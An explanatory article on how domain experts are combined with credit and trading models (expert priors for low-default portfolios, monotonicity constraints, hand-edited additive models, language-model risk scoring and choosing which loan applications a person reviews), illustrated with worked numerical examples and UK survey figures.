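# Keeping domain experts in the loop of financial AI: how judgement and models are combined, and what it does for transparency and robustness

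## What it means to keep an expert in the loop of a financial model

Banks, lenders and investment firms use statistical models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a borrower will repay or what a share will be worth next month. Many of these are learned models, whose parameters a computer fits to past data. An expert here is someone who knows the business that the model describes, such as a credit officer, risk analyst or portfolio manager, rather than the developer who built the model. "Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for giving such a person some say over the result. The phrase covers both an officer who signs every loan and an analyst who looks at a chart once a month, so claims that human involvement makes financial AI clearer or safer depend heavily on which arrangement they refer to.

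### What the models take in and put out

Take an invented bakery that asks its bank for a one-year loan of £100,000. A credit-risk model takes in recorded facts about the firm and puts out a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a stated period, usually one year. In logistic regression, one of the simplest forms of learned model, the computer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score z, and turns the score into a probability:

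PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With made-up weights, the bakery's score comes out like this:

| Input | Bakery's value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | −2.50 |
| Yearly cash flow divided by yearly debt payments | 1.3 | −1.20 | −1.56 |
| Months in the past year over the overdraft limit | 3 | 0.35 | +1.05 |
| Firm less than three years old (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.60 | +0.60 |

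The total is −2.41, which gives a PD of about 8.2%.

The model's 8.2% is an estimate, and the bank still needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose the bank earns £3,000 after costs if the bakery repays and loses £47,000 if it defaults. The bank breaks even where 3,000 × (1 − PD) equals 47,000 × PD, which happens at a PD of 6%. People wrote the policy that makes this figure the cut-off. At 8.2%, the bank would lose about £1,100 per loan on average, so it refuses.

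Real models have many more inputs than this one, and most are harder to read. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Gradient boosting made up 32% of the uses of AI that firms reported, far more than any other type of model. A boosted model adds up a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It has no single weight for "months over the limit", so a loan officer cannot read off that input's effect as in the table.

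A trading model has a similar chain. It uses prices, trading volumes, company accounts and perhaps news to make a forecast, for instance that a share will rise 0.4% over the next week. A second step turns forecasts into positions by weighing the expected gain against the risk and the cost of trading. If buying and selling costs 0.5%, the forecast of 0.4% leads to no trade, much as the cut-off led to no loan. The trading desk gets feedback sooner than the bank, though, and gets it whether or not it trades, because it can see within a week what the share did. The bank waits up to a year to learn whether a loan was repaid, and if it rejects the bakery, it never learns whether the bakery would have repaid.

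### Five points where an expert can enter

An expert can act on the bakery's application at five points, some of them years before the bakery applies.

1. **Before fitting.** The expert shapes what the model can learn. A credit officer might decide what counts as a default, or insist that the PD never falls as the months over the limit rise, whatever a thin patch of the data suggests.
2. **After fitting.** The expert changes the finished model or its rules before the bank uses it, for example by lowering the cut-off or by adding a rule that no firm with unpaid taxes gets a loan.
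3. **In single cases.** The system sends the bakery's file to an officer (a referral), and the officer may depart from the model's output (an override).
4. **Over a whole portfolio.** After a jump in energy prices, a risk committee might raise the PD of every bakery on the bank's books by a quarter, because the model's data contain no such jump. This is an overlay, or post-model adjustment.
5. **As an independent challenger.** Somebody who neither built the model nor earns a bonus from the loans tests it and has the standing to get it changed, which US guidance calls effective challenge.

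The points differ in how many decisions they affect and in what knowledge an expert can contribute. An officer who wrongly overrides the model on the bakery costs the bank one loan at most. A mistaken constraint set before fitting affects every decision the model makes, though a challenger can find it in the model's documentation. At the first two points, an expert can contribute only knowledge that holds for firms in general.

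In single cases, an expert can add soft information, which is what a person learns about a borrower that is hard to record as data. The bakery's officer may know that the bakery went over its limit for three months because one hospital paid its bills late while changing its accounting software, and that the hospital has since caught up. Without those three months, z falls to −3.46 and the PD to about 3.0%, well under the cut-off. The model's estimate is reasonable for firms with that overdraft record, but the officer knows why this firm's record is misleading.

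### Approving decisions and monitoring a system

A person can oversee a system that produces decisions through approval or monitoring. Under approval, nothing happens until the person agrees. Under monitoring, the system decides and acts by itself while the person watches the results and can step in.

If a lender receives 400 applications a day and an officer spends ten minutes approving or refusing each one, the work takes about 67 hours a day, or roughly nine full-time officers. Even then, ten minutes is barely enough to check a detail, such as by calling a hospital about its accounting software. Under monitoring, one analyst might instead review a summary at the end of each week. This is far cheaper, but if a data feed breaks on Monday morning, the system will have made 2,000 decisions on bad inputs before she looks at Friday's figures. An approving officer can prevent an error in a case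 if she notices it. A monitoring analyst limits how long errors continue, and she may be better placed to spot patterns across files, such as refusals of bakeries doubling since last month.

Many systems mix the two. The lender lets the model decide the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones to a person, so that officers spend their time where judgement might matter. How well this works depends on how the system picks the doubtful cases.

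The current pressure is towards monitoring. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The latter are mostly AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal and can act in other computer systems. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers its meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, participants said that agents challenge the very idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a joint industry group suggested predefined circuit breakers as one such limit for the riskiest uses. In lending, a circuit breaker could halt automatic decisions when the refusal rate leaves a set range. The expert would then exercise judgement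 in advance, by choosing the range.

### Transparency for whom, robustness against what

People who want an expert in the loop usually hope for more transparency and more robustness. Neither word means much without a complement.

Transparency is how far a particular audience can find out how a decision was made, and different audiences need different information. The officer reviewing the bakery's file needs to know which inputs raised the PD. A validator, who assesses whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie, needs the data and code to rerun the calculation. The baker wants a reason she can check or act on. A supervisor from the central bank wants to see who made the decision and under what authority. A chart ranking the inputs by their effect may satisfy the officer but be useless to the other three. Such charts are common. The Bank of England found that 81% of firms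 using AI in 2024 used some method to explain its outputs, and 64% used Shapley values, which split a prediction into a share for each input. Yet only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partially understood it.

Robustness is how well decisions hold up against a particular threat. Three matter most here:

- *Bad data.* The bank's records mix up the bakery with another firm of the same name.
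- *Changed conditions.* The bank fitted the model in years of low interest rates, and rates have since tripled.
- *Gaming.* The baker hears that months over the limit count against her, and borrows from her brother for a few days whenever the account runs low.

A human step can improve a decision on one of these counts and worsen it on another. Suppose the officer telephones the hospital, confirms the story about late payments, and approves the loan. This makes the decision more robust against misleading data but less transparent to the validator. He could previously reproduce every refusal from the formula, and now he finds an approved loan with a PD of 8.2% and no record of the call. A written reason would restore some transparency, though he still could not rerun the officer's judgement on a thousand other files. If the officer had taken the baker's word without calling the hospital, the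 bank would have created a new way to game the decision, because applicants could sway an officer with a plausible story that the formula has no input for.

An officer can also rely on the model too much or too little. Automation bias is following a model's output when one's own evidence should have led to a different decision, as when the officer refuses the loan because the screen shows 8.2%, even though she has the hospital's letter in the file. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a model's output although it is more accurate than one's own judgement, as when an officer who remembers two bad predictions stops trusting a model that still outperforms her. A bank cannot tell which problem it has just from how often officers agree with the model. Frequent agreement might reflect a good model or an inattentive officer, and frequent disagreement might come from knowledge or stubbornness.

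### How common human involvement is

The best official figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms repeatedly. In their 2024 survey, firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses. The Bank of England described 24% of these as semi-autonomous, meaning they make a range of decisions alone but bring in a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is about 13% of all uses. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2%.

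A fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Its headline figures on autonomy concern agents only, and they count firms instead of uses. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
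|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 2% in the last row represents about two firms. It matches the 2% of 2024 only by coincidence, since the two figures measure different things, so the match doesn't show that autonomy has stood still.

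Counting firms also hides differences in how much AI each one uses. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI ran 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of the high-stakes ones. A change of practice at one large bank could therefore affect many decisions but barely change the table. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the firms that took part, which may not represent the whole sector, and should be compared with 2024 carefully because the respondents and the questions changed.

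The survey offers little evidence about lending and trading in particular. Productivity and coding agents were the most common kinds, so much of the "decision support" in the first row probably has nothing to do with a credit officer. More tellingly, at most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of a group of sensitive tasks that included executing trades, starting payments and approving outcomes for customers. The banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report that 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) relayed in Chinese. This presumably refers to the choice of what to buy or sell, since software has timed and split orders without a trader's approval for decades.

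Most banking leaders in one survey do not expect the restraint to last. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) summarises the global survey of 300 leaders, by FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, in which 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft sell these systems, which is a reason to discount the forecast somewhat.

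If monitoring does replace approval, many firms have yet to set it up. In the 2026 UK survey, firms widely reported human approval of a system before launch, according to Lewis Silkin, while DIGIT reports that only about half used ongoing monitoring and about half used periodic review. Approval before launch covers the system as it stood that day, so it offers no protection when a data feed breaks six months later. Monitoring is harder when systems come from outside suppliers. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, compared with 24% for those they bought, and bought systems made up 53% of the highest-stakes systems. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 42% of banks had no defined way to switch off a model that crosses a preset limit.

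## Building expert knowledge into the model

Before a bank uses a model, an expert can supply an estimate where there is almost no data, set the direction of an effect before the model is fitted, or correct a curve afterwards. In a variant from late 2026, the expert writes the indicators and questions that a language model uses to rate a borrower.

### Priors where defaults are rare

Small firms like the bakery default often enough for a bank to fit a model to its own records, but some portfolios have hardly any defaults. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, gives as examples loans to governments and financial institutions, and portfolios of a few very large loans. Suppose a bank has lent to 300 water utilities and none has defaulted in the past year. The observed default rate is zero, but if the bank used a PD of zero, it would lend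 as if default were impossible. As Kiefer (2009) argued in *Default estimation for low-default portfolios*, no amount of processing will get a better figure out of such data because the information isn't there, so it has to come from another source.

One place to get it is an expert. In Bayesian updating, she first states what she believes about the PD as a probability distribution, the prior, and the data then shift it. A convenient form for default rates is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Beta(a, b) works like an imaginary record of a defaults among a + b borrowers. After r defaults among n real borrowers, the average of the updated distribution is

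PD = (a + r) / (a + b + n)

so the update simply pools the imaginary record with the real one.

An expert who expects a PD of about 1%, and gives that guess the weight of 100 borrowers, has the prior Beta(1, 99). After a year without defaults among the 300 utilities, her PD is 1/400, or 0.25%. If she had given the same guess the weight of 1,000 borrowers, her prior would have been Beta(10, 990) and her PD after that year 0.77%, about three times as high. A colleague with the prior Beta(4, 196) ends up at 4/500, or 0.8%, because he started from a higher guess (2%) and gave it the weight of 200 borrowers rather than 100.

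The main alternative needs no expert opinion about the utilities. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, ask how high the PD could be before a year without defaults becomes implausible. If defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none among n borrowers is (1 − PD)^n. At a confidence level of 95%, the method takes the PD at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

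PD = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

| Method, for 300 borrowers and no defaults | Starting guess | Weight of the guess | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed default rate | – | – | 0% |
| Prior Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 100 borrowers | 0.25% |
| Prior Beta(10, 990) | 1% | 1,000 borrowers | 0.77% |
| Prior Beta(4, 196) | 2% | 200 borrowers | 0.80% |
| Upper bound, 50% confidence | – | – | 0.23% |
| Upper bound, 95% confidence | – | – | 0.99% |
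| Upper bound, 99.9% confidence | – | – | 2.28% |

At a PD of 0.25%, the bank should expect about three defaults among the utilities every four years, compared with about three every year at 0.99%.

As the last three rows show, the upper bound still depends on judgement, because somebody has to pick the confidence level. Kiefer (2007), in *The Probability Approach to Default Probabilities*, questions why anyone should find it easier to choose a confidence level than a PD. A credit officer can at least compare a PD of 1% with borrowers she has known. Tasche later showed that the bound also contains a prior, because it equals a percentile of the updated distribution for someone who started with a belief slightly more pessimistic than "every PD is equally likely". In Tasche's view, Kiefer's approach only replaces the confidence level with another subjective choice, the expert's. Tasche instead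 suggests starting from "every PD is equally likely" and taking the average of the updated distribution, which requires neither an expert nor a confidence level. For the utilities this gives 1/302, or 0.33%.

The bound also relies on a ranking of borrowers. In Pluto and Tasche's example, a bank has 100 borrowers in its best grade, 400 in the middle and 300 in the worst, and none has defaulted. The method assumes the best grade is no riskier than the others, so it can use all 800 borrowers to bound that grade's PD. This gives 0.37% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.99% for the worst grade, but the 0.37% is not valid if the grading is wrong.

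In their simple form, both methods assume that borrowers default independently of one another. But a drought could hit many utilities at once, so a year without defaults may reflect good weather more than sound borrowers. Pluto and Tasche's bound for the 300 borrowers rises from 0.99% to 2.78% when they allow for a modest correlation, the lowest that the Basel II capital rules assumed for companies. That is a bigger change than switching between any two experts in the table produces. *Default estimation, correlated defaults, and expert information* (Kiefer, 2011) extends the use of an expert's prior to correlated defaults.

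For his 2007 paper, Kiefer elicited a prior from an experienced industry expert for a portfolio of middling risk, roughly S&P's BBB grade. The expert put the probability of default (PD) at 1%, meaning that it was as likely to be higher as lower. Kiefer then asked for the halfway point again, first supposing that the PD was below 1% and then that it was above. The answers were 0.75% and 1.25%. A Beta(6.8, 647) distribution fits these answers, so the expert's opinion counts for as much as the records of about 654 borrowers.

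The expert's three answers carry a lot of weight. With 100 borrowers, the estimated probability of default rises only from 0.90% after no defaults to 1.57% after five. With 1,000 borrowers and 50 defaults, an observed rate of 5%, the prior still holds the estimate down to 3.4%. If the expert formed the opinion in years with few defaults, the bank will be slow to notice when defaults become more common.

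The upper bound errs in the opposite direction, by overstating risk. In a portfolio of 100 borrowers whose true PD is 1%, the bound at 90% confidence is at least 2.28%, even in a year with no defaults. For ten borrowers with no defaults, it is 20.6%. Kiefer counts this against the method. A deliberately high bound may still suit a capital calculation, but it is a poor basis for pricing a loan.

A validator can test an expert's prior by calculating how likely it made the observed data. A year without defaults among 300 borrowers had a probability of about 25% under Beta(1, 99) but only about 2.5% under Beta(4, 196). The second figure is low enough that the validator should discuss the prior with the colleague who chose it. He may know something about utilities that one good year can't show, or he may be too pessimistic. The validator can also compare the result with estimates that use no expert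 judgement, as *Posterior-Based Estimation and Benchmark-Based Validation of Probability of Default* (Komarovaitė, 2026) does with the Pluto–Tasche bound and similar methods.

Neither check catches double counting. An expert who says "about 1%" may be basing that on the portfolio whose record the bank is about to add, in which case the formula counts the same clean year twice. The simplest protection is to ask experts who haven't yet seen the data.

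### Questioning experts and scoring their answers

If the estimated probability of default (PD) depends on the expert's confidence, the bank needs to know whether that confidence is justified. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and seniority is a weak guide to who avoids this mistake.

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, tests experts by mixing the questions the bank needs answered with calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For the utilities, the organiser might ask what share of a neighbouring country's energy suppliers defaulted in 2009. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* describes a project that used this method for an economic forecast. Its facilitator built the calibration questions from past changes in food prices, and the experts then estimated future changes.

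For each question, an expert gives three figures, typically a low one that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization project on foodborne disease, describes how experts are scored on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability of a mismatch with the true values at least as bad as the expert's if her stated percentages were right. Informativeness is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight in the combined answer is proportional to the product of the two scores.

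Suppose two officers each answer 20 calibration questions with a low, middle and high figure. If an officer's percentages are right, the truth should fall below her low figure about once, between low and middle nine times, between middle and high nine times, and above her high figure once. The first officer's counts are 1, 9, 8 and 2, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.83. The second officer prefers narrow ranges, and his counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 give a score of about one in a million. Informativeness changes slowly by design, and a twofold difference already counts as large, so his narrow ranges can't make up for his low accuracy score, and the first officer gets practically all the weight.

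That harshness is deliberate, and the early evidence seemed to support it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reviews comparisons by Roger Cooke, who devised the method, and his colleague Louis Goossens. In 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat a plain average of the experts 44 times. But Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the method's own score, on the same questions that had set the weights, so the test was not independent. Later cross-validation, which sets the weights on some questions and scores them on the rest, still favoured Cooke's weights in most studies, though by a smaller margin.

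A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests that weighting experts by score works better when none are dropped. It used eight simulated experts and 20 calibration questions. The full method drops experts below a cut-off chosen to maximise the combined score, and it put nearly all the weight on one or two experts. On new questions, it did little or no better than a plain average. Keeping all eight and weighting them by score cut the error by 13% to 19%.

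Twenty questions may also be too few to tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements, far more than any bank will ask of a credit officer. A short test can still identify an expert like the second officer, whose ranges missed the truth 12 times out of 20, but it can't rank the others precisely. A bank that has several reasonable experts probably loses little by averaging their judgements.

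### Constraints on the direction of an effect

With more data, the expert no longer has to supply the number, only its direction. A model is monotonic in an input if its output never moves the wrong way when that input rises and all the others stay the same. For the bakery, an extra month over the overdraft limit may raise the PD or leave it unchanged, but may not lower it. Logistic regression is automatically monotonic because each input has one weight, so the expert only has to check the weight's sign. A boosted model follows the data more closely, so its output can rise over part of an input's range and fall over another.

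Suppose the bank's records hold 570 firms that spent five months over their limit, of which 80 defaulted, and 30 firms that spent six months over, of which one defaulted. The default rate falls from 14% to 3%. Thirty firms are too few to show that a sixth month lowers the risk, but a boosted model may well reproduce the drop. A baker who has spent five months over her limit could then improve her chances of a loan by going over it for a sixth.

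To prevent this, the developer marks each input in the fitting software with a plus if the PD may only rise with it, or a minus if the PD may only fall. The software builds each small tree from questions that split firms into groups with different default rates, such as "six months or more?". It rejects any split that would give the group with more months the lower value. It also limits the values that later splits below that point can take, so that a question about another input cannot bring the drop back. Each tree's output then rises or stays flat as the months over the limit increase, and so does the sum of the trees. In the example, the firms at five and six months would end up together, with a default rate of 81 in 600, or 13.5%. In additive models, which have a separate curve for each input, the software can constrain each curve directly.

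A constraint limits how the model can fit the data, which can reduce its accuracy. The usual measure in credit is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities of default (PDs) are accurate, so it should be used with a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment).

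In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) fitted boosted models with and without monotonicity constraints on five public data sets, using three common software libraries. The performance losses below are relative, so a 2.4% loss would reduce an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78.

| Data set | Cases for fitting | Inputs constrained | Cost in AUC | Cost in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (US online loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
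| Give Me Some Credit (consumer loans) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

A large consumer lender can therefore constrain a few well-understood inputs with almost no loss of performance. But on the Polish data, with 41 signs fixed and only about 350 bankruptcies to learn from, the ranking got slightly worse and the PDs got much worse. Banks set prices and capital from the PDs, so checking only the AUC would have missed most of the damage. The German test set had only 300 borrowers, so its results are too noisy to support a conclusion either way.

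Koklev also deliberately fixed the signs the wrong way round. For one of the libraries, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21%. An expert who is sure of the wrong direction can therefore do far more harm than one who gives no direction. On the Polish data, the wrong signs reduced AUC by only 1.6 times as much as the supposedly right ones, which suggests that some of the 41 "right" signs may have been doubtful too. Koklev advises constraining only inputs whose direction experts can defend, and leaving inputs such as age unconstrained, because risk often falls and then rises again.

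The effect of constraints on robustness is less clear than their advocates suggest. Constraints rule out absurd incentives like the baker's sixth month, and they smooth away dips that come from thin data, as Koklev's plots show for the effect of late payments in Taiwan. But Koklev didn't measure stability, so it is unclear whether constrained models also hold up better when conditions change. The closest thing to a test is Lending Club, where the models were trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. The constraints barely reduced predictive performance there, but they brought no real gain either. The test years were calm for lending, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a recession.

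The constraint makes the model somewhat more transparent. A lender can promise every applicant that fewer months over the limit will never count against her if the rest of her file stays the same, and a validator can check this. But the constrained model is still a sum of many trees, and neither the lender nor the validator can see from it why this bakery got 8.2%.

### Correcting a fitted curve

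An additive model is easier to read, and an expert can change it by hand. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + … + fk(xk)

Here y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the PD. The function g turns the PD into the score z, b is a constant, and each f is a curve showing how much one input adds to the score. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the bakery's model, the line for months over the limit rose by 0.35 for each month. In a general additive model, the computer fits the curves to the data, and the expert can look at them.

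Suppose the curve adds 1.7 to the score at five months over the limit but, because of the 30 lucky firms, only 0.6 at six. The bakery's other inputs and the constant add up to −3.46. At five months its PD would be 14.7%, above the bank's cut-off of 6%, so the bank would refuse the loan. At six months its PD would be 5.4%, and the bank would lend. Nobody would find this in a boosted model without looking for it. In an additive model, the curve has a visible notch that a credit officer could recognise as implausible without using statistics.

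GAM Changer is a tool for fixing notches in the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM). In *GAM Changer*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) demonstrate it on a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors expect the risk to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, so they select that stretch of the curve and have the software draw a smooth line across it. While they work, one panel shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy and another shows which patients it affects. A third keeps a history of the edits, where the doctors can explain or undo them.

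The tool can also make a curve monotonic after fitting. According to *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), it finds the curve closest to the original that never falls, giving more weight to parts of the curve based on more cases. On the overdraft curve, this replaces 1.7 and 0.6 with a single value of about 1.65, because the first value is based on 570 firms and the second on 30. The bakery's PD becomes 14.0% at both five and six months.

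When an expert edits a curve instead of constraining it, the computer doesn't refit the model afterwards, so the other curves keep the shapes that suited the old one. If another input, such as the average overdrawn balance, carries some of the same information, its curve may have a matching bump that now has nothing to offset it. Raising the PD of one group also raises the total number of defaults the model predicts. The bank must therefore retest the edited model on data that played no part in fitting or editing, and compare its ranking and its PDs with those of the original. Live accuracy figures are useful while editing, but an expert who keeps adjusting a curve until the figure improves is fitting the model to those data, so the final test needs a separate sample.

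Even a clean retest shows only that the edit did no broad damage, and is little evidence of whether the expert was right. If 5,000 firms in the test sample include a dozen that were over their limit for six months, changing those twelve PDs will hardly move the overall AUC. The notch might even be genuine. Perhaps the bank tolerates a sixth month only after a manager has seen a firm's order book, so the 30 firms were in fact safer than those at five months. The edited curve would then be wrong for those firms, while the original curve would be wrong for a new applicant whom no manager has vetted. Only someone who knows how the bank handles overdrafts can tell which error matters more, and they should record their reason in the edit's history.

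In 2018, the US credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a model from anonymised data on home-equity credit lines and explain it. A team from Duke University entered a model that needed no separate explanation. It grouped related inputs, gave each group its own small score with the directions of the effects fixed in advance, and added up the scores. It predicted about as well as much more opaque models, although banks have often assumed that a model this readable must be less accurate.

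Newer results on other credit data also show little gain from less readable models. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 61,694 applications to the consumer lender Home Credit. Plain logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.720 for boosted trees. On Lending Club loans, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 0.681 to 0.678. The boosted trees used default settings, so a specialist could probably improve their scores. Still, a bank should ask to see the gain before it gives up a readable model for such data, because it would also give up the expert's chance to spot a notch.

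### Writing questions for a language model

All of these methods except the prior need many past defaults, which a lender with a new product doesn't have. Traditionally, such a lender falls back on a list of warning signs defined by experts and counts how many each applicant shows. This count treats all applicants with the same signs alike. JevRisk, a system from Yang and colleagues, keeps the experts' list and adds a language model that interprets the signs in context.

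For Home Credit, ordinary code first checks seven indicators, each a stand-in for one of the European Banking Authority's early-warning signs. They include an instalment paid five or more days late and a monthly instalment of at least 35.5% of income, a threshold that only the top 5% of applicants reach. The code writes the results into a case file with the application and a summary of the credit history. A language model called Jev then estimates the probability that the answer is "yes" to each of two questions: whether the applicant's occupation and type of income in themselves make repayment trouble likely, and whether this applicant will have trouble. The risk score is the product of the two probabilities. Jev is not trained on past repayments for this task.

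Two applicants from the paper show the intended benefit. A 53-year-old labourer, one year in his job, had made 5 of 19 instalment payments late. A 35-year-old police employee with 13 years of service had made 1 of 34 late. Each shows one warning sign, so the count of warning signs rates them the same. JevRisk gives the labourer 0.187 and the police employee 0.010, and only the labourer ran into trouble.

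The advantage is modest across the test sample, which contained 2,000 applicants who had payment difficulties and 2,000 who did not. The real share with difficulties is only about 8%, but the balanced sample does not distort the AUC, because the AUC compares applicants in pairs, one from each group.

| Method, on Home Credit | Past outcomes used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Count of warning signs | none | 0.587 |
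| JevRisk | none | 0.628 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.587 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.640 |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 61,694 | 0.714 |

JevRisk ranks about 63% of pairs correctly, compared with about 59% for the plain count. Ordinary logistic regression does as well as JevRisk once a lender has 1,000 completed loans, and is clearly better by 3,000. The method is therefore useful in the early period of a new product or market. All the scores would be higher in practice, because the test excluded the external credit scores that a lender would normally have. Home Credit's data have been public since 2018, so the language model may have been trained on them, which would inflate its result.

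Removing the experts' indicators and the facts computed for them lowered JevRisk's AUC on Home Credit from 0.628 to 0.611. The question about occupation added only 0.001 on Home Credit, too little to distinguish from chance. It helped more in rating customers for money-laundering risk, though that test used synthetic customers and a bank's own ratings instead of outcomes. Most of JevRisk's performance on Home Credit thus comes from the language model's general knowledge applied to the application and a tidy summary of the credit history, with the experts' list adding a little.

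Experts also choose how to word the questions, and this choice is harder to check than a prior or a constraint. For Lending Club, the researchers asked whether the applicant's recent search for credit made trouble likely, instead of asking about trouble in general. JevRisk reached 0.651 there, against 0.574 for the count, but it is unclear how much the new wording contributed. A validator can recompute every indicator from the records, but to learn how a question affects the scores, he has to change it and run the model again, which shows only that the scores changed, not why. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Jev's judgement remains unexplained and that they did not test it for bias, although occupation can be a proxy for sex, age or ethnicity.

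The occupation question also caused a problem that no one would have predicted from reading it. About 31% of the Home Credit applicants stated no occupation, and Jev tended to rate the blank as riskier than a typical job. The researchers noticed this in a development sample and replaced the answer with a neutral value. Because Jev runs on an outside supplier's servers and its answers can change between versions, a lender would have to repeat this kind of check after every update.

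## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Few lenders can afford to have an officer read every application, so they have to choose which ones she reviews. They usually do this by sorting applications into three queues. dotData, a software vendor, describes how this works for US car loans. The system approves safe applications in a green queue, rejects those in a red queue, and sends doubtful ones in a yellow queue to an underwriter, who decides on the loan and its terms. According to dotData, one underwriter handles 80 to 120 applications a month, at a cost of $40 to $70 per application. Vendors of automation have a reason to overstate the cost of manual work, so the true cost may be lower.

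People review the cases in the yellow queue, where the model gives no clear answer. They don't necessarily decide these cases better than the model would, and a large randomised trial in car lending suggests they may decide them worse.

### What a review is worth

Take a loan that earns £600 if the borrower repays and loses £5,000 if she defaults. The average profit is

600 × (1 − PD) − 5,000 × PD = 600 − 5,600 × PD

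which is zero at a PD of 10.7%. Without a review, the lender approves applicants below that figure and refuses those above it.

Suppose the model estimates an applicant's PD at 11%, so the lender would refuse the loan and earn nothing. If an officer can phone applicants' employers and sort such cases into two equal groups, with PDs of 5% and 17%, the lender can approve the safer group, at an average profit of £320 a loan, and refuse the other. Half the cases then earn £320 and the rest earn nothing, so a review is worth £160 before its cost.

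The lender would approve applicants with a 2% probability of default (PD) without a review. Even if the officer correctly sorted them into groups with PDs of 1% and 3%, the lender would still lend to both groups, so the review would have no value.

The general rule is to refer a case only if the expected gain from the person's decision exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs £60, and the officer can always split cases into groups six percentage points above and below the model's estimate, the lender should refer everyone with a PD between 6.9% and 14.6%. The width of this range, which resembles a yellow queue, depends on the officer as well as the model. If her phone calls moved the estimates by only one point, even the most valuable review would be worth only £28, and the lender should refer nobody. If she sorted applicants with a PD of 11% no better than chance, the lender would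 approve half of a loss-making group and lose £8 per application, plus the £60 review cost.

The amount at stake also matters. On the bakery's £100,000 loan, where the bank stood to earn £3,000 or lose £47,000, the same six-point split at a PD of 8.2% would be worth £950, but a queue defined by score alone treats both loans alike.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose 50 applications a day pass this test but the officers can handle only 20. The lender should rank the 50 by expected gain and refer the top 20. If the twentieth has an expected gain of £110, the effective price of a review that day is £110, regardless of the officers' wages.

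Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version for any number of people and models. Write μ_a(x) for how well decision-maker a can be expected to do on case x. The best policy sends each case to whoever has the highest value of

μ_a(x) − λ_a

where λ_a is a "shadow price" on that decision-maker's time, set so that everyone ends up with their intended share of the work. For one model and one officer, this means ranking cases by the officer's lead over the model. Even an officer who is better at everything should get the cases where her lead is largest, which needn't be the hardest ones.

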